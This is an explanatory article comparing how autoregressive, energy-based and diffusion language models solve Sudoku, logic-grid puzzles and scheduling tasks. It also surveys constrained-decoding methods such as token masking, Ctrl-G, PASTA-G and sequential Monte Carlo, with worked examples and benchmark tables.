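CRAM is simple enough to explain completely. For every pair of cells i and j, it has a table K of costs, one for each combination of digits. It also has a cost B for each digit in each cell. The energy of a filled grid x adds up the costs that apply:

E(x) = sum of Kᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs of cells + sum of Bᵢ(xᵢ) over all cells

Training takes each digit of a solved grid in turn and adjusts the costs to make that digit more probable given the other 80. It doesn't involve solving any puzzles. After 42 milliseconds on one graphics processor, not counting start-up, CRAM has positive costs for equal digits in exactly the 810 pairs of cells that share a row, column or box, and all its other costs are zero. It has learned the rules of Sudoku from solved grids, without being given a list of which cells affect each other.

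To solve a new puzzle, the program fixes the clues, fills the other cells with random digits and then changes one cell at a time. Suppose each clash adds 1 to the energy, and a cell contains a 5 that clashes with one 5 in its row and another in its box. Changing it to an 8 that clashes with only one cell lowers the energy by 1. Sometimes every single-cell change would raise the energy even though the grid is still wrong, so the search includes some random moves. The program runs four searches from different starting grids and stops as soon as one reaches an energy as low as that of the training solutions.

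CRAM never returned a wrong grid in these tests. Its few failures were searches that ran out of moves. Five of the other solvers, including Energy-Based Reasoners, returned a wrong grid in 0.05% to 3.54% of the puzzles on which they stopped. CRAM also adapts its computation to difficulty, doing about 22 times as much on the hardest group of puzzles as on the easiest.

These results complicate the critics' complaint that next-token prediction supervises only one local step. CRAM's training is also local, with one digit predicted at a time, yet it learns the rules for the whole grid. When Hoover and colleagues instead trained the same energy through all ten steps of a solving process, it solved only 48.8% of puzzles after about five hours. The important difference from next-token prediction is that CRAM learns to predict each digit from all the others, including later ones. It also uses a search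 at test time to correct its mistakes.

CRAM learned quickly because Sudoku requires learning very little. It reached 98% accuracy with only 30 different training puzzles, each in 100 versions, whereas Energy-Based Reasoners needed 700. With a single hand-set penalty for equal digits, CRAM solved every test puzzle. Hoover and colleagues therefore warn against using such easily solved benchmarks to judge whether a method will scale. They write that a high score shows only that a model has learned "a few pairwise rules between answer cells". The warning also applies to Kona's 96.2%, although Kona's puzzles came from a different set.

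### When the rules change with every puzzle

Sudoku-Bench (Sakana AI, 2025) combines standard sudoku puzzles with modern variants that have additional rules, often unique to one puzzle. In one variant, which Sakana AI commissioned, digits along a drawn line must alternate between odd and even. In another, the solver must trace a rat's path through a maze of teleporters.

CRAM could not learn such a rule in its usual way, because it needs many solved grids with the same rules, and a variant may be the only puzzle of its kind. A language model can at least read the instructions. But in Sakana AI's first tests, OpenAI's o3 was the only model that solved any of the puzzles, and it solved about 5%. The models often placed digits in steps that each looked consistent, and met a contradiction only near the end. They then failed to backtrack, and either gave an almost finished grid or said that the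 puzzle had no solution.

By March 2026, the newsletter The Aggregate Digest listed GPT-5 with high reasoning effort as the leader on Sudoku-Bench's 4×4 grids, at 80.0%. GPT-5 solved 25.7% of the 9×9 grids. The 9×9 result isn't comparable with GPT-5.2's 6.9% in the Kona demonstration, because the puzzles, rules and time allowed all differed.

In *HRMモデルの Sudoku-Benchへの適用* ("Applying the HRM Model to Sudoku-Bench"), Karasawa and Ichikawa tested the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a specialist recurrent model, and recent language models on 100 standard Sudoku-Bench puzzles from the Japanese publisher Nikoli. The specialist still had the advantage, scoring high while the language models scored low.

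These language models are all older than the leading ones of late 2026, and the gap may have closed since. Wizwand's *PPBench*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists a top Sudoku success rate of 97.8%. If a general language model achieved that without running code, the difference that Logical Intelligence reported has mostly disappeared.

### From a grid to an open-ended task

Sudoku is a good test of sweeping claims about autoregressive models because one counterexample can refute them. Shah and colleagues' model wrote its answers token by token and solved 94% of its test puzzles, so training can overcome the supposed structural limitation, at least on puzzles that require no guessing. The ability to revise clearly helps on harder puzzles. But none of these experiments gave an autoregressive model both practice at backtracking and as much running time as the recurrent solvers had.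 Since energy-based and autoregressive models can in principle represent the same distributions, the experiments mostly compare what each system learned and how much it searched.

Drawing conclusions about tasks without a grid is much harder. CRAM begins with 81 cells and nine possible values for each. A request for a conference programme or a contract comes with no such list, and many answers of different lengths could be acceptable. Working out the variables and constraints is a large part of the job. Even some puzzles need more than costs between pairs of visible cells. In Maze-Hard, where the task is to find a shortest path through a maze, the answer depends on each cell's distance from the goal, and Hoover and colleagues had to add hidden variables to CRAM to solve it. Chen and colleagues' system solved 99.4% of Sudoku-Extreme in one attempt but only 87.4% of Maze-Hard, and they leave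 open whether their method can scale to larger models and more general problems.

Choosing the order freely helps in Sudoku but can hurt performance on ordinary text. When Kim and colleagues trained transformers to predict text in scrambled orders, the models did worse the further the order departed from left to right. Logical Intelligence itself recommends language models for translating to and from natural language, and reserves Kona for the reasoning in between.

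The company also argues that an architecture that can't handle Sudoku won't be able to supervise industrial control systems or billions of dollars in transactions. That may be true, but solving Sudoku is weak evidence that a system could do those jobs. An energy function with one hand-set number solves every test puzzle in Sudoku-Extreme but can't do anything else.

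## Logic-grid puzzles and staff rosters: writing in order against revising a draft

A logic-grid puzzle describes a row of houses and several attributes of the people in them, such as name, drink and hobby. No two houses share a value for any attribute, and the clues determine which value belongs to which house. The rules are given in sentences, so solving the puzzle takes reading as well as search, but the answer is a small table that a program can check.

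Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, give an example with three houses. The names are Eric, Arnold and Peter, the drinks are milk, water and tea, and the hobbies are photography, cooking and gardening. There are six clues:

- Arnold is not in the first house.
- Eric drinks milk.
- The photographer is not in the first house.
- The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker.
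- Arnold drinks water.
- The milk drinker is not in the second house.

The milk drinker has a neighbour on the left, so cannot be in house 1, and the last clue rules out house 2. Eric is therefore in house 3 and the cook is in house 2. Arnold cannot be in house 1, so he is the cook in house 2. That leaves Peter in house 1 with tea. Eric must be the photographer, so Peter is the gardener. House 1 is solved last, but it is the first row of the answer table.

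With N houses and M attributes, there are (N!)ᴹ ways to fill the table, because the N values of each attribute can go in N! orders. Three houses and three attributes give 6³ = 216 tables. Adding a fourth attribute raises that to 1,296, while adding a fourth house instead raises it to 13,824. Six houses with six attributes give about 10¹⁷.

### ZebraLogic scores in early 2025 and now

Lin, Le Bras and colleagues generated 1,000 puzzles, 40 in each of 25 sizes from 2×2 to 6×6. Their program picks a random solution, lists clues that are true of it, and deletes clues as long as that solution remains the only one that fits. The table shows the percentage of puzzles that models filled in without a mistake. Ignoring the clues, small grids can be filled in fewer than 1,000 ways, medium ones in fewer than a million, large ones in fewer than 10¹⁰, and extra-large ones in more.

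| Model | All | Small | Medium | Large | Extra-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (reasoning model) | 81.0 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 78.0 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 78.7 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 73.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2 | 84.7 | 28.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 32.6 | 81.3 | 22.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 12.8 | 39.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

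The researchers called this decline the "curse of complexity". Making Llama 50 times larger doubled its score on small puzzles but barely helped on large ones. Sampling many answers helped more, if there was a way to pick out the correct one. Among 128 answers from GPT-4o, at least one was correct for 69.1% of puzzles, compared with 31.7% for a single answer. A majority vote reached only 38.0%. On extra-large puzzles, 128 answers included a correct one only 7% of the time.

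The paper concludes that the decline suggests "inherent constraints" on the reasoning of models at the time, but later scores have made that conclusion out of date. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) lists 94.2% for a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists 96.1% for a Qwen reasoning model with 32 billion, less than a twelfth of the size of the Llama model that scored 32.6%. In *HyperLogic* (2026), which used 200 of the puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all of them, GLM-5.3 solved 99.5% and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 98.5%. These models still write one token at a time, but they reason at length before answering.

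Some of the improvement may come from practice with the format, since developers can generate any number of such puzzles for training. *HyperLogic* also tested the three models on 195 new Chinese puzzles that people and AI agents wrote in ordinary language before anyone translated them into logic. GPT-5.6 Sol answered every part correctly on 77.6% of these, DeepSeek V4 Pro on 51.8% and GLM-5.3 on 45.6%. On a harder set with more possibilities to track, none of the seven models tested got more than 16% right by answering directly. Letting them write and run code added 17 to 40 percentage points. A solver also helped small open models with very large logic grids, up to 8×10, in *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, 2026). The models solved at most about 1% by themselves and up to 84.75% when they translated the clues for the solver.

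### Hard for a solver, hard for a model

The number of possible tables is a crude measure of difficulty, because a few strong clues can make a large puzzle easy. So Lin, Le Bras and colleagues also ran each puzzle 32 times through the Z3 solver and counted conflicts, the contradictions that forced it to backtrack. A puzzle with no conflicts usually needs only straightforward deduction. Most models did poorly on puzzles with more than 20 conflicts. OpenAI's o1-preview generated about 400 hidden reasoning tokens per conflict on puzzles with fewer than 20, and its reasoning stopped getting longer above 30 conflicts.

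Puzzles with more conflicts also tend to have more cells and clues, so size alone could explain why the same puzzles appear to be hard for both models and solvers.

*Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, 2026) uses pairs of logic formulas that are similar in size but differ in how hard they are for a solver. Each formula describes a network in which every link is on or off, and specifies whether the number of active links at each point is odd or even. Every active link touches two points, so the counts must add up to an even number. The formulas require an odd total, so they cannot be satisfied. A solver proves this quickly if the network is shaped like a ladder, but much more slowly if the links are tangled. At about 60 variables, the tangled networks caused 51 times as many conflicts on average as the ladders.

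Three language models had to say whether such formulas could be satisfied. Llama 3.3 was 20 percentage points more accurate on the ladders and Mistral Large 3 was 17 points more, but Llama 4 was 32 points less accurate. On average, accuracy was 1.7 points higher on the ladders. All three models did very badly on a set of random formulas that were even easier for the solver.

However, the formulas given to the models had only 12 to 30 variables, and up to 24 variables the tangled networks caused only three to four times as many conflicts. The models also gave only a verdict, which could be a guess. So the experiment shows that a conflict count can't tell us how hard a formula is for a model without a separate test, but it doesn't show that search effort never matters to a model.

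The wording of a problem can matter more. Verma also used formulas stating that a number of pigeons fit, one per hole, into a set of holes with one fewer hole than there are pigeons. Llama 3.3 correctly rejected all five standard versions. When Verma renamed the variables and shuffled the order, which doesn't change the logic, the model's accuracy fell to 6.7%. Llama 4 got all the standard versions wrong and did hardly any better on the renamed ones.

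Beyer and Reed (2025), in *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, did something similar with the Zebra and Einstein puzzles, two famous logic grids whose solutions are widely available online. Their collection, Mystery-Zebra, keeps the logic of each puzzle but replaces some of its content, such as turning drinks into hobbies. GPT-4o filled in the original Einstein puzzle almost perfectly. With all five categories replaced, it got about one cell in five right, the same as random placement. Replacing only the items, such as "yellow" with "azure", had nearly the same effect. DeepSeek-R1 stayed accurate with two categories replaced, but its accuracy fell when more were changed. These are older models, but the result is a good reason to test models on newly generated puzzles.

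### Two models tuned on the same puzzles

Jeon and colleagues made the closest comparison yet between writing an answer in order and revising a draft. They fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models, the autoregressive Llama 3.1 and the masked diffusion model LLaDA, on the same 30,000 logic grids, with each cell written as a single token. They tested both on ZebraLogic-Hard, a set of 500 new puzzles with search spaces similar to ZebraLogic's but about twice as many solver conflicts. Before fine-tuning, each model solved fewer than 1% of these puzzles.

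Their method, Blackboard, relies on mean confidence. This is the probability of the most likely value in each blank cell, averaged over all the blanks. If three blanks have top probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the mean confidence is 0.7.

A drop in the model's confidence can reveal a dead end, as in the schedule for Ana, Ben and Cam. Suppose the model has learned an energy-based distribution in which tables that break fewer rules are much more probable. After "Ana Monday, Ben Wednesday", Tuesday is the only day for Cam that breaks no rule, so the confidence is close to 1. After "Ana Monday, Ben Tuesday", every day for Cam breaks exactly one rule, so the three days are equally likely and the confidence drops to 1/3.

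The signal can also mislead. If the draft has both Ana and Cam on Tuesday, Wednesday is clearly the least bad day for Ben, so the confidence is high although no choice can rescue the schedule. Jeon and colleagues' theoretical result has the same gap. They proved that

average broken rules − fewest possible ≤ (number of blanks ÷ β) × ψ(mean confidence)

Here β measures how strongly the distribution favours tables that obey the rules, and ψ is a function that falls to zero as confidence approaches 1. "Fewest possible" refers to completions of the current draft, and for a bad draft that number is above zero. The proof also assumes exact probabilities, which a trained model only approximates.

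In practice, the signal worked well on logic grids. When the model had filled half the cells, mean confidence averaged 0.975 on puzzles it went on to solve and 0.835 on those it got wrong. Solved puzzles also had higher confidence than failed ones of the same size. Blackboard uses the signal as follows:

1. **First pass.** The model fills the grid one cell at a time, starting with the cells it is surest about.
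2. **Trigger.** The program looks at the last fifth of that pass. If mean confidence never fell below 1.0, it accepts the grid. Otherwise, it blanks the grid and starts again.
3. **Search.** Whenever mean confidence is below 0.9, the program tries the five most probable values in each blank cell, fills in three steps ahead for each, and continues with the branch that has the highest mean confidence.
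4. **Backtracking.** When mean confidence is 0.9 or more, the program fills a cell and keeps the value only if confidence doesn't drop. If no value passes, it searches.

This backtracking undoes only the latest choice, whereas an ordinary solver can return to any earlier one. The program never checks the grid against the clues and relies entirely on the model's probabilities.

| Model and method | All | Small | Medium | Large | Extra-large |
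|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, single pass | 34.6 | 80.8 | 48.0 | 8.8 | 0.8 |
| Llama, self-critique | 26.2 | 68.0 | 33.6 | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama, told which clues it broke | 36.6 | 82.4 | 51.2 | 11.2 | 1.6 |
| LLaDA, single pass | 78.4 | 100.0 | 94.4 | 68.0 | 51.2 |
| LLaDA with Blackboard | 90.4 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 87.2 | 75.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, not tuned | 73.2 | 76.8 | 84.8 | 72.8 | 58.4 |

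A beam search that kept 64 partial answers raised Llama's score only to 35.0%.

### Order, revision and practice

LLaDA was 44 points ahead of Llama before it revised anything, and revision added another 12. Jeon and colleagues argue that next-token prediction limits how a model can work on a problem, and that a draft open to revision removes the limit. But revision can't explain the first 44 points, because in a single pass LLaDA keeps every value it writes, just as Llama does. Much of that lead probably comes from being able to fill the easiest cells first. In the three-house puzzle, LLaDA could start with Eric in house 3, while Llama had to begin with house 1.

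Llama also had no chance to work out house 1 beforehand, because both its prompt and its training called for only the table. Filling cells in a helpful order can partly make up for missing reasoning, as it did in Shah and colleagues' Sudoku experiments, but Llama had to fill the table from top to bottom. The two models' original training also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture.

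Feedback from a perfect checker raised Llama's score by only two points. A program listed exactly which clues Llama's table broke, and Llama rewrote the whole table, up to three times. This is weak evidence against the argument that an outside check can make up for early commitment, because Llama had been trained only to turn a puzzle into a table, never to repair one. The researchers left out repair training to keep the two models' training equal, but LLaDA's ordinary training already involves repair, since it consists of filling in arbitrary blanks around existing values. The result shows that feedback does little for a model that hasn't learned to use it. The fall to 26.2% with self-critique is also weak evidence, because the test required a model tuned to print tables to write an analysis.

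Better evidence that early mistakes matter comes from LLaDA itself. The researchers took the 108 puzzles that it failed in a single pass and gave the model 15% of the correct cells, and it then solved 94 of them. Usually one or two correct cells were enough, so a few wrong values had spoiled most of these grids.

GPT-5.4 Thinking, which was not tuned on these puzzles, scored lower than Blackboard and solved fewer small puzzles than medium ones. A lack of search can't easily explain the weaker results on small puzzles, which need the least search. The wording of the clues may be one reason. The puzzle generator uses relations such as "far left", whose exact meaning the tuned models could learn from 30,000 examples but GPT-5.4 had to infer. On the original ZebraLogic puzzles, converted to single-token cells, Blackboard raised LLaDA's score from 80.9% to 85.6%. That is a good result for an 8-billion-parameter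 model, but well below the near-perfect scores of the leading reasoning models.

### Nurse rosters and job shops

Jeon and colleagues repeated the comparison on two scheduling tasks, again with 30,000 training examples each. In nurse rostering, each cell in a table of staff and days is marked day, late, night or off. Only one roster satisfies all the rules, which fix certain shifts, forbid some sequences and set how many people must work each day.

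In job-shop scheduling, each job visits several machines in a set order, and each machine handles one job at a time. The aim is to finish all the jobs as early as possible. Many schedules can tie for the best time, and any of them counts as correct in the table.

| Model and method | Logic grids (hard set) | Nurse rosters | Job shops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, single pass | 34.6 | 13.8 | 45.0 |
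| Llama, beam search | 34.8 | 14.8 | 71.2 |
| LLaDA, single pass | 78.4 | 73.0 | 70.0 |
| LLaDA with Blackboard | 90.4 | 76.4 | 80.2 |
| GPT-5.4, standard mode | 24.4 | 15.8 | 11.0 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted to reason step by step | 35.4 | 51.0 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 73.2 | 86.0 | 77.0 |

Revision helped on the rosters only because the program used it sparingly. The trigger sent 98 of the 500 rosters for revision, which corrected 19 and introduced errors into 2 correct ones. When the researchers revised every roster, accuracy fell from 73.0% to 57.4%. High mean confidence was a good sign that a finished roster was correct, but it worked poorly as a guide for building a new one.

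On job shops, if its confidence is low, Blackboard samples ten complete schedules, calculates when each would finish and keeps the fastest valid one. It doesn't revise a draft. An autoregressive model can sample schedules in the same way, and Llama reached 63.0% with ten samples. Beam search raised Llama's score to 71.2%, slightly above LLaDA's single pass. Keeping several alternatives works better here than on logic grids, probably because there are many good schedules. Blackboard's small lead over GPT-5.4 Thinking could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for Blackboard's score runs from 76.1% to 83.9%.

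The three GPT-5.4 rows are the most relevant to the dispute about next-token prediction. The model writes from left to right in all three, but it scores 49 to 70 points higher in Thinking than in standard mode. Blackboard adds 3 to 12 points to LLaDA's score, which had less room to improve. A fairer comparison for LLaDA would be a Llama model tuned on worked solutions to the same 30,000 puzzles and given as much computing time as Blackboard uses.

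## Forced formats: blocking tokens that break a rule

In the logic-grid experiments, Llama could write any value in any cell, including one that broke a clue. In constrained decoding, a program limits these choices by blocking or reweighting tokens as the model writes, so that the output obeys a rule. Developers mostly use it for text that other software has to read, such as JSON, a format that stores data as labelled fields.

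Suppose a model has to turn an order into `{"items": [12, 7], "total": 19}`. The standard method is token masking, and Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2024), in *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling*, describe the usual recipe. For each token, the program does the following:

1. It tracks where the text stands in a grammar, a formal description of the permitted strings, and lists the tokens that may come next.
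2. It sets the probability of every other token to zero.
3. It renormalizes, dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1.
4. It samples a token and updates its position in the grammar.

Suppose that after `"total":` the model gives 50% to "19", 20% to "20" and 30% to the word "about". JSON doesn't allow a bare word there, so the program blocks "about". The probabilities of "19" and "20" then rise to 71% and 29%.

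If the program blocks every token that would make it impossible to finish the output within the grammar, every finished output is well-formed. But the JSON grammar governs brackets, commas and quotation marks, and can't require a total to equal the sum of its items. If the items add up to 19, a total of 20 is still well-formed. A developer who needs the right total can leave that field out of the model's output and calculate it with ordinary code.

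Generation also has to finish. A model can repeat itself inside a valid structure until it reaches its token limit, which happens more often with smaller models, according to *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025). Combining a mask with other filters can leave no token to choose. Iturbide, Yovine and Carrasco (2026), in *A Formal Approach for Understanding the Behavior of Constrained Language Models*, made GPT-2 write a number as "0." followed by digits, choosing only from its 200 most probable tokens. About 43% of runs got stuck. After "0.7", for example, neither another digit nor the end marker was among the 200. Their fix is to backtrack and permanently block the token that led to the dead end. The model can still produce every output it could finish before, but with different probabilities.

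### The schedule under a mask

The schedule for Ana, Ben and Cam shows both dead ends and changed probabilities. Each must take a different day from Monday to Wednesday, Ana comes before Ben, and Cam cannot take Wednesday. Suppose the model assigns every day equal probability, and the mask blocks only days that would break a rule given the people already placed.

| Ana | Ben | Cam | Probability | Result |
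|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday | no day left | 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 | Dead end |
| Monday | Wednesday | Tuesday | 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6 | Valid |
| Tuesday | Wednesday | Monday | 1/3 | Valid |
| Wednesday | no day left | | 1/3 | Dead end |

Half of all runs hit a dead end. The valid runs split one third to two thirds between the two schedules, although the model gives both equal probability. The split is uneven because Ben has two permitted days if Ana gets Monday, and the one that leads to a valid schedule gets half the probability, while if Ana gets Tuesday, Ben's only permitted day gets all of it. Restarting after each dead end would remove the invalid runs but leave the split unchanged.

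A stricter mask that also blocked dead ends would happen to fix both problems here. Like the filter on the logic formula, though, such a mask doesn't remove all distortion in general, and what remains can be large. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example in which a grammar accepts strings of five bits, but a string that starts with 0 may contain only zeros. The grammar therefore accepts 17 strings: 00000 and the 16 that start with 1. If the model gives all five-bit strings the same probability, each accepted string should have probability 1/17. No run meets a dead end under the mask, but the first bit is still 0 half the time, and the mask then forces the other four bits to be 0, so 00000 has probability 1/2.

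### The exact correction

As in exact sampling, a token's correct probability is the continuation mass after writing it divided by the mass before. Let s be the text so far, y a possible next token and h(s, y) the chance that the unmasked model, having written s and y, would finish with a valid output. Then

p(y | s, valid output) = p(y | s) × h(s, y) ÷ h(s)

Here h(s) is the same chance before writing y. It is the same for every candidate, so the program only has to multiply each token's ordinary probability by h and renormalize. (Multiplying h(s, y) by the probability of writing s and y gives the continuation mass.) *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves this formula for constrained decoding in general. For Ana's day, it gives the right proportions:

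| Ana's day | Model's probability | Chance of a valid finish | Product | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1/27 | 1/2 |
| Tuesday | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1/27 | 1/2 |
| Wednesday | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Masking is the same formula with h set to 1 for every permitted token. The true h can be very hard to compute, as the proofs about logic formulas showed. Ahmed and colleagues point out that even requiring a text to end with "dog" means adding up the probabilities of all texts that do. The more advanced methods therefore estimate h or correct for its absence.

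### Estimating the future with a simpler model

GeLaTo (2023) and its successor Ctrl-G (2024) train a small hidden Markov model to approximate the language model, and compute h from the smaller model. A hidden Markov model generates text by moving between a limited number of hidden states, each with its own probabilities for the next token and the next state. Because what comes next depends only on the current state, a program can compute every h for this model exactly by filling in a table backwards from the end of the text.

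Ctrl-G handles any rule that a finite-state machine can check. *Meta-Ctrl* (2026), which applies Ctrl-G to robot plans, lists including required keywords, fixing the length and filling gaps among Ctrl-G's demonstrated uses. The output always obeys the rule because a token with no valid completion gets a weight of zero. The relative probabilities of valid outputs are only as accurate as the companion model's approximation of the language model.

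Finite-state machines can't check brackets that may be nested to arbitrary depth, as JSON and most programming languages require. Large models can also fail at nesting when unaided. In *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models*, Scribner, Vergari and Belle (2026) asked four open models for a short, correctly nested sequence of square and angle brackets. The models consistently failed, including one with 1.6 trillion parameters.

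A parser handles nesting with a stack, a list of the brackets still open. Ctrl-G can imitate a stack of limited height, but it needs a separate state for each possible sequence of open brackets, so two kinds of bracket nested 20 deep require about a million states. In July 2026, Scribner and colleagues introduced PASTA-G, which avoids this by treating the brackets on the stack one at a time and storing results only for single brackets. Suppose two brackets are open, four tokens remain, and the last token must close the outer bracket. If each token is equally likely to open or close a bracket, a given bracket closes in exactly one token with probability 1/2 and in exactly three with probability 1/8. The inner bracket can take one token and the outer three, or the inner three and the outer one, so the probability of success is 1/2 × 1/8 + 1/8 × 1/2 = 1/8.

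For sequences of up to ten tokens, PASTA-G's probabilities matched those computed by enumerating every continuation. Its running time grew with the square of the sequence length, while Ctrl-G's grew exponentially. But these tests used brackets and tiny companion models with two hidden states. Real language models also split text differently from grammars, for instance by joining a space to the following word, and Scribner and colleagues have not yet resolved that mismatch.

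### Correcting the samples

Other methods learn from samples instead of training a companion model. Discarding every invalid output and trying again is exact, but *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that the number of attempts has no limit.

ASAp, a version of grammar-aligned decoding, estimates h from its own past samples. It starts by setting h to 1 for every permitted token, as masking does, and lowers the estimate whenever a sample reveals probability that the model assigned to illegal tokens. In the five-bit example, if the first sample is 00000, the mask blocked a 1 that had probability 1/2 at each of the last four positions, so the estimate for starting with 0 falls to (1/2)⁴ = 1/16. The estimate for starting with 1 stays at 1. The next sample then starts with 0 with probability 1/17, which is the correct value. Every sample obeys the grammar, but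 the proportions are reliable only once past samples cover enough of the possible outputs, which is hard to achieve for long programs.

Sequential Monte Carlo steering writes many outputs in parallel and shifts effort toward the more promising ones. Suppose the program starts with 600 copies of the schedule, 200 for each of Ana's days. It weights each copy by the share of the model's probability for Ben's day that the mask leaves. The weight is 2/3 if Ana has Monday, 1/3 if she has Tuesday and 0 if she has Wednesday. The program redraws 600 copies in proportion to these weights, which gives about 400 with Monday and 200 with Tuesday. Ben's choice then turns about 200 of the Monday copies into dead ends. The other 200 Monday copies and all 200 Tuesday copies can still be completed. The next redraw removes the dead ends and leaves about 300 copies of each valid schedule. With only a few copies,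 the proportions can be far off and every copy can fail. Scribner and colleagues say the method measurably improves generated code and data, but they expect it to need many copies.

Ahmed and colleagues' own method, locally constrained resampling, starts with a complete draft that may break the rule. The model scores every version of the draft that differs in one token to get probabilities for each position. The program treats the positions as independent, removes all invalid combinations and samples from the rest. It then picks one of several such samples at random, using weights that correct for the difference between this approximation and the model. Ahmed and colleagues prove that every result obeys the rule, though the proportions of different results become exact only as the number of samples grows.

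With this method, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved 100% of Sudoku puzzles with ten empty cells, compared with 44.9% for GPT-4o mini and 26.2% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. We can learn little about the model from this result, because the constraint contained all the rules of Sudoku. If a puzzle has one solution, any method that guarantees a valid grid must return it, even with random probabilities. A path-finding task is more informative, because the constraint only required a valid path and the network had to find the one with the lowest total weight. The share of paths with the lowest total weight rose from 62.0% to 78.1%.

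Training can also teach the model to avoid permitted tokens that lead to poor endings. *GrammarRL* (2026) makes this possible by keeping the mask on during reinforcement learning and rewarding whole outputs.

### Searching under logical rules

A mask can enforce more than grammar if a program can compute the legal next steps. Ma and Hu (2025), in *Logically Constrained Decoding*, had nine small open models play chess against the Stockfish program. Without a mask, 897 of 900 games ended when the model attempted an illegal move. A mask based on the rules of chess reduced that number to zero, but the models still lost 898 games and drew the other two. They may have played below their ability because Ma and Hu did not let them reason before a move.

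The same approach worked much better on logic proofs. The task was to derive a contradiction from the claim that three pigeons fit in two holes, one per hole. No model succeeded without help in 50 attempts, but every model succeeded every time when a mask allowed only sound steps. On such a small problem, sound steps can lead to a contradiction even without much strategy, whereas legal chess moves don't tend to lead to a win.

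*SEM-CTRL* (Albinhassan, Madhyastha and Russo, 2026) adds a search for the goal. It combines a grammar with logical rules and uses a logic solver to check which tokens keep the rules satisfied. In Blocksworld, a task about rearranging stacks of blocks, one rule forbids picking up a block while holding another. Picking up and putting down the same block forever would break no rule, so the system also scores plans by their distance from the goal. It tries different continuations, returns to earlier points in the text and explores promising branches more. Every finished output obeys the rules, but only the search makes it likely to solve the problem. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

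| Task | Llama 1B alone | Llama 1B with SEM-CTRL | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal runs of a, b and c | 3.3 | 100 | 93.3 |
| Four runs of letters with matching lengths | 0 | 100 | 93.3 |
| Repeating a string | 10.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Colouring graphs of up to five points | 0 | 100 | 75.0 |
| Sudoku, 3×3 and 4×4 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Blocksworld | 0 | 74.0 | 98.5 |

A model with one billion parameters beat OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini on three kinds of task, all of them small, but lost by a wide margin on Blocksworld, the hardest. The small model's system also had a rulebook and a score for each attempt, which o4-mini lacked. On 50 Blocksworld problems, the logical rules alone raised the small model's accuracy from 0% to 6%, and search without rules raised it to 12%. Together they raised it to 76%. Sampling many plans under the rules and keeping the best reached 56%, so much of the gain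 did not require elaborate search.

### Do forced formats make answers worse?

Developers have long suspected that forcing a model to answer in JSON makes it reason worse. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of masking, which blocks tokens that break the format. They tested six open models on mathematics, science and logic grids, with four formats. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and masking lowered it by 1.6. Most of the loss disappeared when the models reasoned freely first and formatted the answer afterwards.

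Three newer closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost little or nothing when Lee and colleagues asked for a format without enforcing it by masking. But when masking forced GPT-5.4 nano to write in XML, another data format, its mathematics score fell by 59.4 points. Masking for JSON did not lower its score.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, compared models with the mask on and off, keeping the prompt and expected format the same. Across eleven open models, masking matched or improved accuracy. They also proved that masking can't lower the probability of a correct answer if the mask permits that answer and the reasoning before it stays fixed. This is because renormalizing divides the probability of each token in the answer by the total probability of the tokens the mask permits at that step, which is at most 1.

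This is compatible with the distortion in the schedule example. Without a mask, each valid schedule has probability 1/27. The mask raises one to 1/6 and the other to 1/3, although they should stay equally likely. In the five-bit example, a string that starts with 1 stays at 1/32 under the mask, whereas exact correction would raise it to 1/17. Masking can therefore be no worse than using no mask and still be much worse than exact correction.

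Nguyen and colleagues found the largest gains, up to 17.4%, with masks that contained information about the answer. They measured these gains mainly on the task of joining the last letters of four names, where the mask required exactly four letters, and on a longer version of that task. Masks on the reasoning itself had mixed effects. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" generally helped, but it lowered one model's score on competition mathematics by 6.6 points.

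A mask applied from the first token can leave the model no room to reason. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that models with under three billion parameters may then produce a "wrong answer, valid schema". The distortion at each step also grows as the permitted tokens become less probable. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) measures it as ln(1/α), where α is the total probability of those tokens, which gives 0.1 when α is 90% and 4.6 when α is 1%. The paper proposes letting the model write an unconstrained draft first, which makes the required tokens more probable when the mask begins.

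### Who writes the rules, and where the cost returns

Someone has to state every rule in a form that a program can check at each token or on a whole draft.

| Method | Rules it can enforce | What someone must write | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar mask | Formats, including nested ones | A schema or grammar, often available already | Distorted probabilities |
| GeLaTo and Ctrl-G | Keywords, lengths and other finite-state rules | A pattern or finite-state machine | A companion for each language model, and tables that multiply as rules combine |
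| PASTA-G | Nested formats | A grammar for a parser with a stack | The same companion, and work that grows steeply with length |
| Grammar-aligned decoding | The same as a grammar mask | The same grammar | Many samples |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | Rules or scores that apply to unfinished text | A grammar or scoring program | Many parallel outputs |
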